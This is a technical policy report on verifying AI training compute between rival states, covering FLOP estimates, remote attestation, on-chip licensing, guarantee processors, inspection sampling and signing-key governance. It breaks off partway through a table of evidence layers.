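# Hardware verification of AI training compute: how mature it is and how long treaty-grade checks would take

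## What hardware verification would check, and why it starts from training compute

Hardware verification of AI training is a set of methods that use the chips, or devices attached to them, to show how much computing an AI data centre did and what kind of work it was. It matters most when the parties to a limit do not trust each other. Suppose two rival states promise not to train an AI model beyond a certain size. Each needs to know that the other is keeping the promise, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its models, training data or code, which are worth a great deal of money and may be military secrets. In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party whose hardware is examined, and the verifier is the party that needs convincing. Under most agreements each state would be both.

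*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, argues that an agreement's political prospects can depend on its verifiability, meaning how well the states involved can tell whether the others are complying. Domestic rules have so far operated with little verification. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that these regimes rely on figures reported by the developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Self-reported figures may be enough for a regulator with courts and subpoenas, but they are not enough for a rival state.

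### The size of a training run

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers through multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total number used to train a model is its training compute. Training runs on AI accelerators, chips that do very many of these operations at once. Most developed from graphics processors (GPUs), and Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference for comparison. A cluster is a set of accelerators, often tens of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one model together.

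Take a run of 10^26 FLOP. A chip of the H100 class can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-managed run gets perhaps 40% of that, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips but nearly eight years on 1,000, which is why most proposals cover only large clusters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025 (xAI's Grok-3) and projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

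The same calculation also gives a verifier an upper limit. If 30,000 such chips were in a building for 96 days, they did at most 2.5×10^26 FLOP, which would require running at peak speed throughout. From the chip count alone, the verifier still can't tell whether they did one run of 10^26, a dozen smaller ones, or no training at all because they spent the whole period answering customers' questions with a finished model (called inference). These limits are also getting very high. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) puts the largest site's capacity at more than 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Knowing a data centre's location, and even its chip count, therefore leaves most of the verification problem unsolved.

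### Why compute, and how well it stands in for capability

AI models are made from compute, data and algorithms, and only compute is physical. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases its case for governing compute on this difference. Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs so much power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking and cooling, and needs an industrial building. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or leaked dataset can spread easily. Finally, it can be quantified in chips and operations per second, unlike the talent of a research team.

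The concentration of the chip supply chain also helps. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The United States has used this concentration since October 2022, when its export controls barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. But export controls apply at the point of sale, so they do not themselves reveal where a chip ends up (smuggling is a known problem) or what it is used for.

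Counting training compute also makes sense because a model is harder to contain once it exists. Barnett observes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A state that wants to contain a trained model therefore has to watch every small cluster that could hold a copy, and no one can convincingly prove that all copies are gone.

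Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what people worry about, and the link between them is weakening because better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the compute needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year; Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. After two years at a factor of 3, the capability that took 2.9 million chip-days in the example takes about 320,000, or 96 days on some 3,300 chips, which is still a sizeable installation. After two years at a factor of 60, it takes about 800 chip-days, or a little over three months on a single eight-chip server. A limit on compute might last for years at the slower rate, with revisions, but at the faster rate it would be obsolete soon after it was negotiated.

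The objection also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, describes a developer who trains a large "teacher" model above a legal threshold, never releases it, and sells the distilled model, which falls below the threshold. This is a real loophole in a law that counts compute separately for each model. It seems a smaller problem for a scheme that accounts for all large workloads in a data centre, because the teacher's training is a large run that the scheme would also cover. Distilling or fine-tuning a model that someone else has already trained is harder to detect, and fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the original compute.

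Inference-time computing, which lets a finished model work for longer on each question, also adds capability after the training compute has been counted. Nor does more training reliably make a model more capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

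The best reply to the efficiency argument is that most of the measured gains seem to depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributed 88% of the progress made between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale and partly by extrapolation, to two changes that help more in larger training runs: the move from an older network design to the transformer, and a rebalancing of model size against quantity of data. If that is right, a developer confined to small runs would have gained far less than the headline rates imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explores the consequence in a simple model where better algorithms raise capability only while there is training compute for them to use, so progress eventually stalls if developers stop adding compute.

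This reply is limited because its evidence stops in 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows that a lasting shortage of compute might push research towards better use of small runs, and a treaty limit would create such a shortage. Barnett's answer on inference-time computing applies only if dangerous amounts of it need large clusters, which are already monitored.

I think most parties to the debate would still accept that verification can gain time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concedes that holding back a given capability indefinitely is probably not viable, and sees the job of verification as overseeing the frontier while others prepare defences. The compute threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that the search for hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail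 when it does. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of that size would need about 290 days for the run in the example, so what satellites can detect today roughly matches today's thresholds, but it will not for long if the compute needed keeps dropping.

Some in the industry would rather measure the model directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity is a more direct measure of capability than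 a count of operations. But a verifier who tests a model's perplexity still has to know that it is the strongest model the other side has, which requires checking what ran in the data centre. Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the rule, much of the work lies in establishing which models, data and code the large clusters used.

### How a machine vouches for itself

A count of operations is unreliable if the machine's owner can rewrite it. The standard safeguard is remote attestation, in which a device signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the general form for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. The method is not specific to AI, and a bank might use it to decide whether to deal with another company's server.

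At the factory, the manufacturer places a secret signing key in the device, or the device generates one that never leaves it, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts up, a small program in read-only memory measures the next piece of software, usually by computing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes), and only then hands over control. That piece measures the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. No layer can alter the record that an earlier layer made of it.

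The verifier now sends the device an unpredictable number, called a nonce. The device joins the nonce n to its measurements m and signs both with its secret key k, giving a signature s = Sign(k, m, n). The verifier accepts the report if s is valid under the certified public key, n is the number it just sent, and m matches the approved values. The nonce stops the owner from replaying an old report, recorded when the machine's measurements still matched those values. But the measurements may still date from a start-up weeks earlier, because the signature proves only that the device signed them after the challenge arrived.

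Attestation depends on a root of trust, which consists of the read-only program, the key and the circuitry around it. Nobody measures these parts, so the verifier has only the manufacturer's word for them. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so an organisation may trust machines on its own premises but not those that others own. An arms-control verifier has to check chips that a rival owns, houses and can tamper with for as long as it likes, and one side may also distrust the manufacturer. Nvidia already sells accelerators with a form of attestation, but it designed the feature for cloud customers, whose security concerns are much milder.

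Discussions of "chip security" tend to conflate attestation with three other functions. Attestation shows which device is reporting and what software it runs. Metering counts the computation that a chip or cluster performs, location checks put bounds on where the device is, and enforcement stops or slows it if its use breaks a rule. Without attestation, the owner could falsify the meter's reading. Attestation alone can show that a chip runs approved firmware, but not whether it performed 10^20 operations or 10^24. Location checks can confirm that a chip is in the right country, but not whether it is training a forbidden model.

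Ansari regards the main obstacle to enforcement by remote shut-off as political, since few states would accept a switch under foreign control. Enforcement can also be separated from verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, verifies what states do with nuclear material and leaves punishment to others, chiefly the UN Security Council. The usual umbrella term, hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM), covers any function built into AI hardware to report on, prove or limit its use, so someone who says "HEMs are feasible" may mean any of these functions.

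### Declared work and undeclared work

In Baker and colleagues' approach, the prover first declares confidentially which large clusters it owns and what they did. The verifier then checks that the declared work matches its description and that the prover left out no large work. If both checks succeed, no large violation remains. By "large" they mean what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months.

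Suppose the owner of the 30,000-chip cluster declares one training run of 5×10^25 FLOP over the 96 days, which is under an agreed limit, and inference for the remaining time. The verifier needs evidence that this run, with the declared code and data, produced this model and took about that much computing, and that the model has any properties the agreement requires. Because the run accounts for only half of the cluster's useful capacity, the verifier must also confirm that the declared inference really was inference and that it used the other half. There may also be an undeclared cluster elsewhere, such as in a warehouse or on a military base.

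Instruments on chips can help with everything inside a declared building. They do little about undeclared buildings, for which the verifier has to rely on chip registries, satellite images, power records, whistleblowers and spies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but had identified the facilities for only 15% of them. They also find that eight proposals for international agreements focus more on controlling known facilities than on finding unknown ones. This matters because, as Baker and colleagues argue, a prover who means to cheat will try to evade whichever check is least likely to catch it. Even an excellent meter on declared chips does not make a state that cheats elsewhere more likely to be caught.

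### Whom the checks must withstand

How strong a check has to be depends on who is trying to evade it. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties and mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and a properly enforced start-up sequence can in principle counter them. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack hardware physically, though only selectively, using equipment anyone can buy. States have semiconductor laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits.

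Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to be tamper-evident, even against a state, meaning that an attack may succeed but leaves traces an inspector can find later. It does not have to be tamper-proof, which would require it to resist any physical attack or disable itself in response. Ansari compares this standard to the IAEA's. A state could feasibly alter one chip in a laboratory, but altering the thousands needed for a large violation is much less feasible. If a fraction f of the chips in a cluster show tampering and inspectors examine n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in the example cluster, over the same 96 days, would occupy about 3,000 chips, a tenth of the total. Inspecting a random sample of 29 chips would then give a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

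That figure is optimistic, since it assumes that inspectors can get in and will recognise any tampering they see. Baker and colleagues note that hardware which is only tamper-evident needs random inspections, so a state that chooses this easier engineering option must also admit foreign inspectors. Sampling also offers no protection against what Ansari considers the more serious threat from states, a flaw planted during design or manufacturing. Every chip would carry the flaw, so none would look different from the others. Inspectors would have to compare finished chips with a trusted design, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

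No standard defines "treaty-grade". In this report, it means strong enough for a state to rely on against a rival state that owns and holds the hardware, without exposing the rival's secrets. A mechanism that would satisfy an export-control office or a cloud customer may therefore fall well short. Protecting those secrets is as demanding as the other requirements. The prover may suspect that a monitoring device is a foreign listening post in its most sensitive building, so both sides have to be able to vet the device, and it should reveal very little, ideally no more than a pass or a fail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds the practical aim of using equipment that can be installed in existing data centres.

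Treaty-grade checks can fall short of certainty, and Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for 90% confidence. The verifier must also account for false alarms. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a bug in the verifier's own software. False alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, but the checks will stop deterring anyone if the prover can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction. The builders of a treaty-grade system therefore need to know its false alarm rate, which they can measure only by running it for a long time on real workloads.

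## Designs that build metering and licensing into the chip

One way to get a trustworthy count of a cluster's computation is to build the counter into its chips. Since 2023, researchers have published designs for accelerators that log what they do, and for accelerators that stop when a signed license expires. Most of the figures in these engineering proposals are estimates for hardware that had not been built.

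### Snapshots and sampled chips

Shavit (2023) proposed an early scheme of this sort in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model). During training, each accelerator chip holds part of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) in its memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the low-level software it loads at start-up) would freeze the chip, copy its part of the weights to the prover's storage and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would keep the hash in protected memory, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The verifier learns nothing about the model from the hash, but the prover cannot swap in different weights later.

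Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral place to which the prover ships the servers. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for tampering. For every hash, the prover would have to supply a training transcript, which contains the data, settings and intermediate weights that led to the snapshot. The two sides would re-run parts of the transcript without showing its contents to the verifier. Laboratory tests would have to determine how reliably these re-runs expose a false transcript.

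Over a period of T days, the number of chips to inspect is roughly

s = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where p is the chance of success the verifier wants, q is the share of the prover's chips that took part in the forbidden run, and f is the average number of snapshots each chip logs per day. This is the sampling rule from the previous section, with an allowance for chips that happened to log nothing. Take a run of about 10^25 FLOP that a prover completes in 30 days somewhere among 100,000 H100s. At full speed it needs some 3,800 chips, so q is 3.8%. If a chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors have to examine about 63 chips a month, or around 770 a year.

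Shavit extended the calculation to a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and got 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. This estimate rests on generous assumptions. An inspector who checks 1,000 chips a year has less than two hours for each, which may be enough to read a log but is hardly enough to find alterations a state laboratory has made inside the chip. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier chips, already double the assumed stock. The guarantee also covers only runs at least twice the permitted size, because a snapshot from the first half of such a run looks the same as one from a legal run that stopped there.

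More frequent snapshots would mean fewer inspections but slower training. The chips in a large run work in step, so a pause on one can hold up all the others. If each of 30,000 chips took a snapshot every ten days, one of them would pause about every 29 seconds. If each pause stopped the whole cluster for one second, the cluster would lose about 3.5% of its computing time.

Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or, say, modelling the climate. Until someone finds one, some chips will need an exemption, and the guarantee will cover only the chips that the prover has allowed to be monitored.

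Shavit addresses physical possession by relying on inspectors to find any tampering afterwards. This can deter a prover that will cheat only if it can still appear compliant, but it does not stop a state that decides to break the agreement openly.

### Licences that run out

Stopping such a state would require the hardware itself to stop working. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date and, where the rules require it, that the chip has a current operating licence. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. The approved software could also attest to facts about the work, such as how much computing a training run used.

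Much of this technology is already commercially available. Phones use it to block unauthorised apps, and many online games use a security chip to catch cheats. But CNAS warns that commercial versions do not usually protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

According to the CNAS report, tamper evidence can be enough against adversaries who want to stay hidden, but if an adversary doesn't mind being discovered, the chip has to disable itself before the attack succeeds. CNAS therefore suggested starting with licences in firmware, then adding tamper evidence and working towards tamper-proof chips. It estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

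Kulp and other researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, worked out the licensing idea in 2024 and called it offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a licence, which is a signed file that permits a certain amount of work; a meter, which measures the work; and a throttle, which slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count arithmetic operations, data moved to memory, traffic between chips, energy or time. Intel already sells some processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence.

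*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version. Each licence names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. When the chip starts up or its allowance reaches zero, the firmware looks for a new licence. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that its number is higher than any used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. It then records the number, adds the cycles to the allowance and counts down as the chip runs. The chip does no computing without a valid licence. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the security features this needs, but they don't show how much protected memory it has left for recording used licences.

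Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 runs at a little under two billion cycles a second, so the licence would last about six days. The 96-day training run in the previous section would use about 15 licences per chip, or 450,000 for the cluster. If each licence permanently used up one bit of memory, a chip with 100 spare bits would run out in less than two years. Longer licences would solve that problem, but a regulator who wanted to halt training would have to wait longer for them to expire.

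Licensing is useful to a verifier because chips cannot do more work than their licences allow, so the number of licences issued limits the chips' total work even if nobody reads the meters. But clock cycles measure only how long a chip is in use, so the regulator would issue the same 15 licences per chip for a forbidden training run as for three months of answering customers' questions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) therefore proposes quotas in FLOP, set by a national regulator or treaty body that could pause AI development by withholding renewals. Such quotas require a meter that counts operations and that the owner cannot alter.

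### Many small locks on one chip

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block performs a minor but necessary task, such as routing data left or right, and keeps its own usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random nonce, which the owner passes to the authoriser, and the authoriser signs a licence valid only for that nonce. If the signature matches the public key built into the circuit, the block increases its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and the block stops doing its task when the allowance reaches zero.

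An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them. Stealing a key from the chip would not help, because the chip holds only the public key. Ansari sees the redundancy as the design's strength, but considers it a weakness that the blocks are exposed across the whole chip, with no single boundary protecting them. Petrie mainly considers attacks by a secret project with about a billion dollars, and treats defending against a state that possesses the chips as a more ambitious goal.

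The estimate of the space needed is short. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, at four transistors each, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 transistors per block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 4×10^8 transistors

4×10^8 ÷ 8×10^10 = 0.005, or 0.5%

The 0.5% figure is a count of transistors, used as a stand-in for area, and covers only the blocks. The chip also needs wiring and control logic to collect thousands of nonces and return each licence to the right block. Designers have to fit the blocks in without delaying signals on the busiest paths, and test that a faulty block won't stop a legitimate customer's work. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical layout and would require substantial work from chip designers. The figure is also based on today's compact signature method, but Petrie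 would like some blocks to use methods that resist quantum computers.

The nonces could also be a problem for secrecy. Petrie puts the data leaving the chip at about 10 kilobytes, which is about right for a thousand blocks. 10,000 blocks with 16-byte nonces would produce 160 kilobytes per chip, or almost 5 gigabytes for a cluster of 30,000 chips, each time the licences are due. The data is random by design, so the owner of a secret data centre cannot tell by inspecting it whether it contains anything else. One of Petrie's alternative blocks uses a serial number and a counter instead of a random number. That would ease the worry because the owner could predict the output, but every block would need its own permanent memory.

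### A guarded processor beside the chip

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, moves the checking to a separate "guarantee processor". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds both. If sensors detect a break-in, a circuit wipes the secret keys the device needs to sign reports, and can also destroy the AI chip. Because the guarantee processor is much simpler than the AI chip, its makers could publish the design for rival states to examine.

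FlexHEG can report on a whole cluster without revealing details, for instance by certifying only that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train. Adding up work across chips is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip keeps a single running total, B reports 3,000, which includes A's work. A then adds that to its own 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips did only 3,000 operations between them.

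*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) solves this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate entry for every chip. Each processor attaches its list to the data it sends. The receiver compares that list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip, so A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list for a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips routinely exchange.

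The method also has to account for outside data, since the product of an earlier training run could be brought back in as if it were new input. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor approve large amounts of incoming data or that the system delay them for months. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 through successive runs would take at least 30 months. The delay would also inconvenience an honest developer with a large new dataset, who would probably choose the auditor.

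Performance is a more general objection, because everything entering or leaving the chip has to pass through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting that traffic at about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and can do 1.98×10^15 simple operations a second:

(900×10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98×10^15) ≈ 3%

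Encrypting all traffic to the chip's main memory would take about 11%. Their rough guess is that developers would tolerate 1–2% overhead in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political backing. So 3% might be acceptable under a treaty, and dedicated encryption circuits could reduce it. But the 3% does not cover communication delays or the work of checking the rules, and Ansari still regards the total overhead of passing all traffic through such a processor as an open question.

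The enclosure is probably the hardest part. It has to keep out tools while letting out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and chips fail often enough that technicians need access. A larger enclosure is easier to design, but the more chips it contains, the sooner someone will have to open it. Petrie and Aarne found only four security devices on sale with the top rating under the US standard for physical protection, and they think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

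This is less ambitious than the original aim. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called for a device that nobody could bypass, even with sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling it. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues expected that early versions might have to compromise on security, and Petrie and Aarne thought tamper evidence was enough for verifying past work. A chip that destroys itself is needed only to enforce a promise about future use that the owner must not be able to break.

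### The counters that chips already have

FlexHEG's list of operations is only as accurate as the figure for each chip. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can get this figure from the accelerator's performance counters, program code or power use. The cheapest design would use only the counters. An H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its connections, mainly to help engineers find out why a program is slow.

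*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) applies such counters across a company's working Nvidia chips. The method multiplies the share of time that a chip's matrix-multiplication circuits are busy by its clock speed as a share of full speed. A chip whose circuits are busy half the time at 80% of full speed is doing roughly 40% of the work it could. The method needs no changes to users' software, so it can cover every job in the fleet. However, it gives a percentage of peak performance, and the peak depends on the number format. An H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a verifier who wants a total in FLOP also has to know which format the chip used.

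These results come from an owner measuring its own machines, which had every reason to want accurate measurements. Ansari considers counters the weakest of the three architectures against a hostile owner, because firmware can access them and they were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari suggests using counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and keeping guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

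*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) presents a method meant to work without trusted counters. The method gives the GPU calculations to perform and uses their timing and memory behaviour to judge whether the chip is busy. These statistical signs of activity could expose a crude lie about whether a chip is idle, but they fall well short of an operation count for a treaty.

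### Limiting how chips connect

RAND's other proposal, the fixed set, restricts communication between chips instead of counting their computation. The manufacturer or regulator authorises a group of chips to exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. Since 1,000 H100-class chips need years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a fixed set of that size provides most of the control that a meter would. The owner can also run smaller jobs without reporting them.

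O'Gara and colleagues describe a more flexible version, the adjustable cap, in which chips authenticate one another and connect only up to an authorised number. Data centre conditions make both versions difficult to implement. Chips in large clusters break down regularly, so the design must allow replacements without also allowing extra chips to be added. Network layouts and suppliers also differ, and a single chip or switch can usually detect only the devices next to it.

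The larger threat comes from training methods that need less communication. Developers want to train models across several sites, and if they can do this efficiently, slow links between fixed sets of chips will no longer stop them from training one model across many sets. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to weaken limits on cluster size more than it weakens licensing, because a licence restricts each chip wherever it is.

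### Who signs the licence

A chip that needs regular permission to run gives power to whoever grants that permission. If one government held the signing key, it could shut down another country's data centres by withholding licences, perhaps during a dispute unrelated to AI. A state could object for this reason even if it had no doubts about the engineering, because the key holder has this power only if the licensing works.

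The usual answer is to divide the key among several regulators. Petrie suggests requiring all of them, or a fraction such as two thirds, to sign each licence. This protects against a stolen key and prevents any one regulator from approving a forbidden run. It protects less well against a shut-down, because the chip stops when signatures are missing. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, six must agree to keep the chips running and any four can stop them. The scheme works even less well between two rivals, because each can halt the other's chips by withholding its signature if both must sign, and each can license its own chips if one signature is enough.

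Votes on changing the rules are safer, because the existing rules can stay in force if the parties cannot agree. Petrie and Aarne describe FlexHEG updates that need approval from k out of n parties, with higher majorities for larger changes. But Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chip stop working unless its owner installs an update every few months, to keep security flaws from lingering. A deadlock over the next update could then shut down the chip as well.

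One remedy is a minimum level of service that no later vote can take away, perhaps with the chip running at reduced speed. The parties would have to choose that level carefully, because a higher minimum offers more protection but leaves less to govern. Petrie and Aarne also point out that if the permanent minimum version has a security flaw, nobody can repair it without the users' cooperation.

The blocs' distrust extends to hardware as well as votes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider letting each bloc build the protective enclosures for its rival's chips, since each would want them to be hard to open. They reject this arrangement for guarantee processors, because one bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. They suggest instead that each device contain two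 processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs differ. Doubling the parts might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. The design also protects the metering count better than the owner's access, because a fault or a deliberate trick in either processor could stop the chip.

The most convincing answer is to leave out the off-switch. Petrie and colleagues note that a FlexHEG configured only for verification gives states no new power to coerce one another, and that even in the full design the tamper response is self-contained so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A treaty would then depend on detection and political consequences, as nuclear safeguards do. The hardware could no longer enforce compliance after a state decided to leave, but it would only need to be tamper-evident.

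### From paper to hardware

None of these papers reports a complete FlexHEG device or a manufactured chip with security blocks. The closest is a FlexHEG prototype, mentioned by Petrie and Aarne, that measures a chip's power use at high resolution. It shows that a device outside the accelerator can collect relevant data, but not that the data yields a reliable FLOP count or that the device would survive an attack. In April 2026, Ansari also cited the lack of functional prototypes for on-chip mechanisms.

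Petrie and Aarne propose an independent development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. It would build a tamper-evident enclosure and an open-source guarantee processor, then develop methods for recording a workload and checking it against the rules. They favour putting the processor in the network card because data-centre owners can replace the card without a redesign of the accelerator. The programme would still need help from chip designers or data-centre operators to install its hardware, and the manufacturer must sign any changes to an accelerator's own firmware.

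Chip companies currently have little commercial reason to do this work for a treaty that does not exist. CNAS has proposed giving them access to export markets in return. In a December primer, CNAS (2024) again suggested that the US government define a set of security features and exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. This could fund much of the basic engineering, but a rival state would have good reason to distrust mechanisms built to American requirements.

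The research agenda that O'Gara and colleagues drew up after a 2024 workshop leaves basic choices open, including which quantities to meter and how to keep the readings reliable when the owner tries to falsify them. Other open questions are how to extend secure attestation across many servers and how to check licences on hundreds of thousands of chips. O'Gara and colleagues consider major changes to accelerators less promising than equipment that owners can add to existing ones, because manufacturers are meanwhile producing ever more chips without these mechanisms.

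## Designs that check a data centre from outside the chip

States that wanted an agreement soon would have to verify the chips they already have. Many researchers have therefore turned to equipment that a data centre can add around its chips, such as devices on the network cables, sensors on the power supply, and a separate computer that re-runs a sample of the declared work.

One reason to check from outside the chip is the cost of replacing existing chips with ones that can check their own work. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier chips would cost $600 billion. The new chips might not stay secure for long, because manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Intel counted 55 new vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and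 AMD's features for confidential computing and roots of trust. Designers of such chips must also trade speed against security, and their customers mostly pay for speed.

### Whether two rivals can trust the same chip

A deeper objection is that neither side can prove to the other that its chips haven't been tampered with. Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only its dopants, the trace impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because the circuit layout stayed the same, even an electron microscope would probably miss the change. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two nuclear powers could both trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya therefore advises the field to put much less effort into processors that both sides are meant to trust.

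In Cankaya's alternative, each side brings a computer that it trusts. Both computers do the same calculation, and no answer leaves until their results match. The only parts both sides must trust are passive ones, such as one-way optical links, enclosures and the splitters that copy a light signal into two fibres. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope.

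Baker and colleagues are less pessimistic about joint trust. A chip's designer could disclose the layout, inspectors could strip and scan a random sample of chips layer by layer, and observers could watch the factory. Baker and colleagues consider several of these steps technically ambitious but think they may be feasible given enough time. They also allow that existing security features might prove good enough. The two positions have common ground, since the version of FlexHEG with one processor from each bloc relies on the same principle as Cankaya's paired computers. They differ more over whether to put the checking equipment in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator or on a cable where technicians can replace it.

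Cankaya's approach only partly avoids the supply-chain problem. According to the same draft, making some processors trustworthy even to one country's own security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure. Cankaya aims to deploy the system in weeks or months, which would be difficult unless a state can adapt parts it already trusts. Some states may be able to, because air-defence networks already use reprogrammable chips from hardened supply chains.

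### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues organise the options into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that, if fully built, could verify an agreement by itself, covering both declared data centres and hidden clusters.

| Layer | Evidence about declared data centres | Evidence about hidden clusters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign certificates for the code, data and results of every job | Chips refuse to run without permission | Unsolved hardware security; old chips may need replacing |
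| Network taps | Analysts compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | Inspectors track chips from factory to destruction, or servers lock themselves | The strongest taps need redesigned network hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show how hard chips worked; recomputation tests the declarations | Inspectors track chips, or servers lock themselves | Large margins of error |
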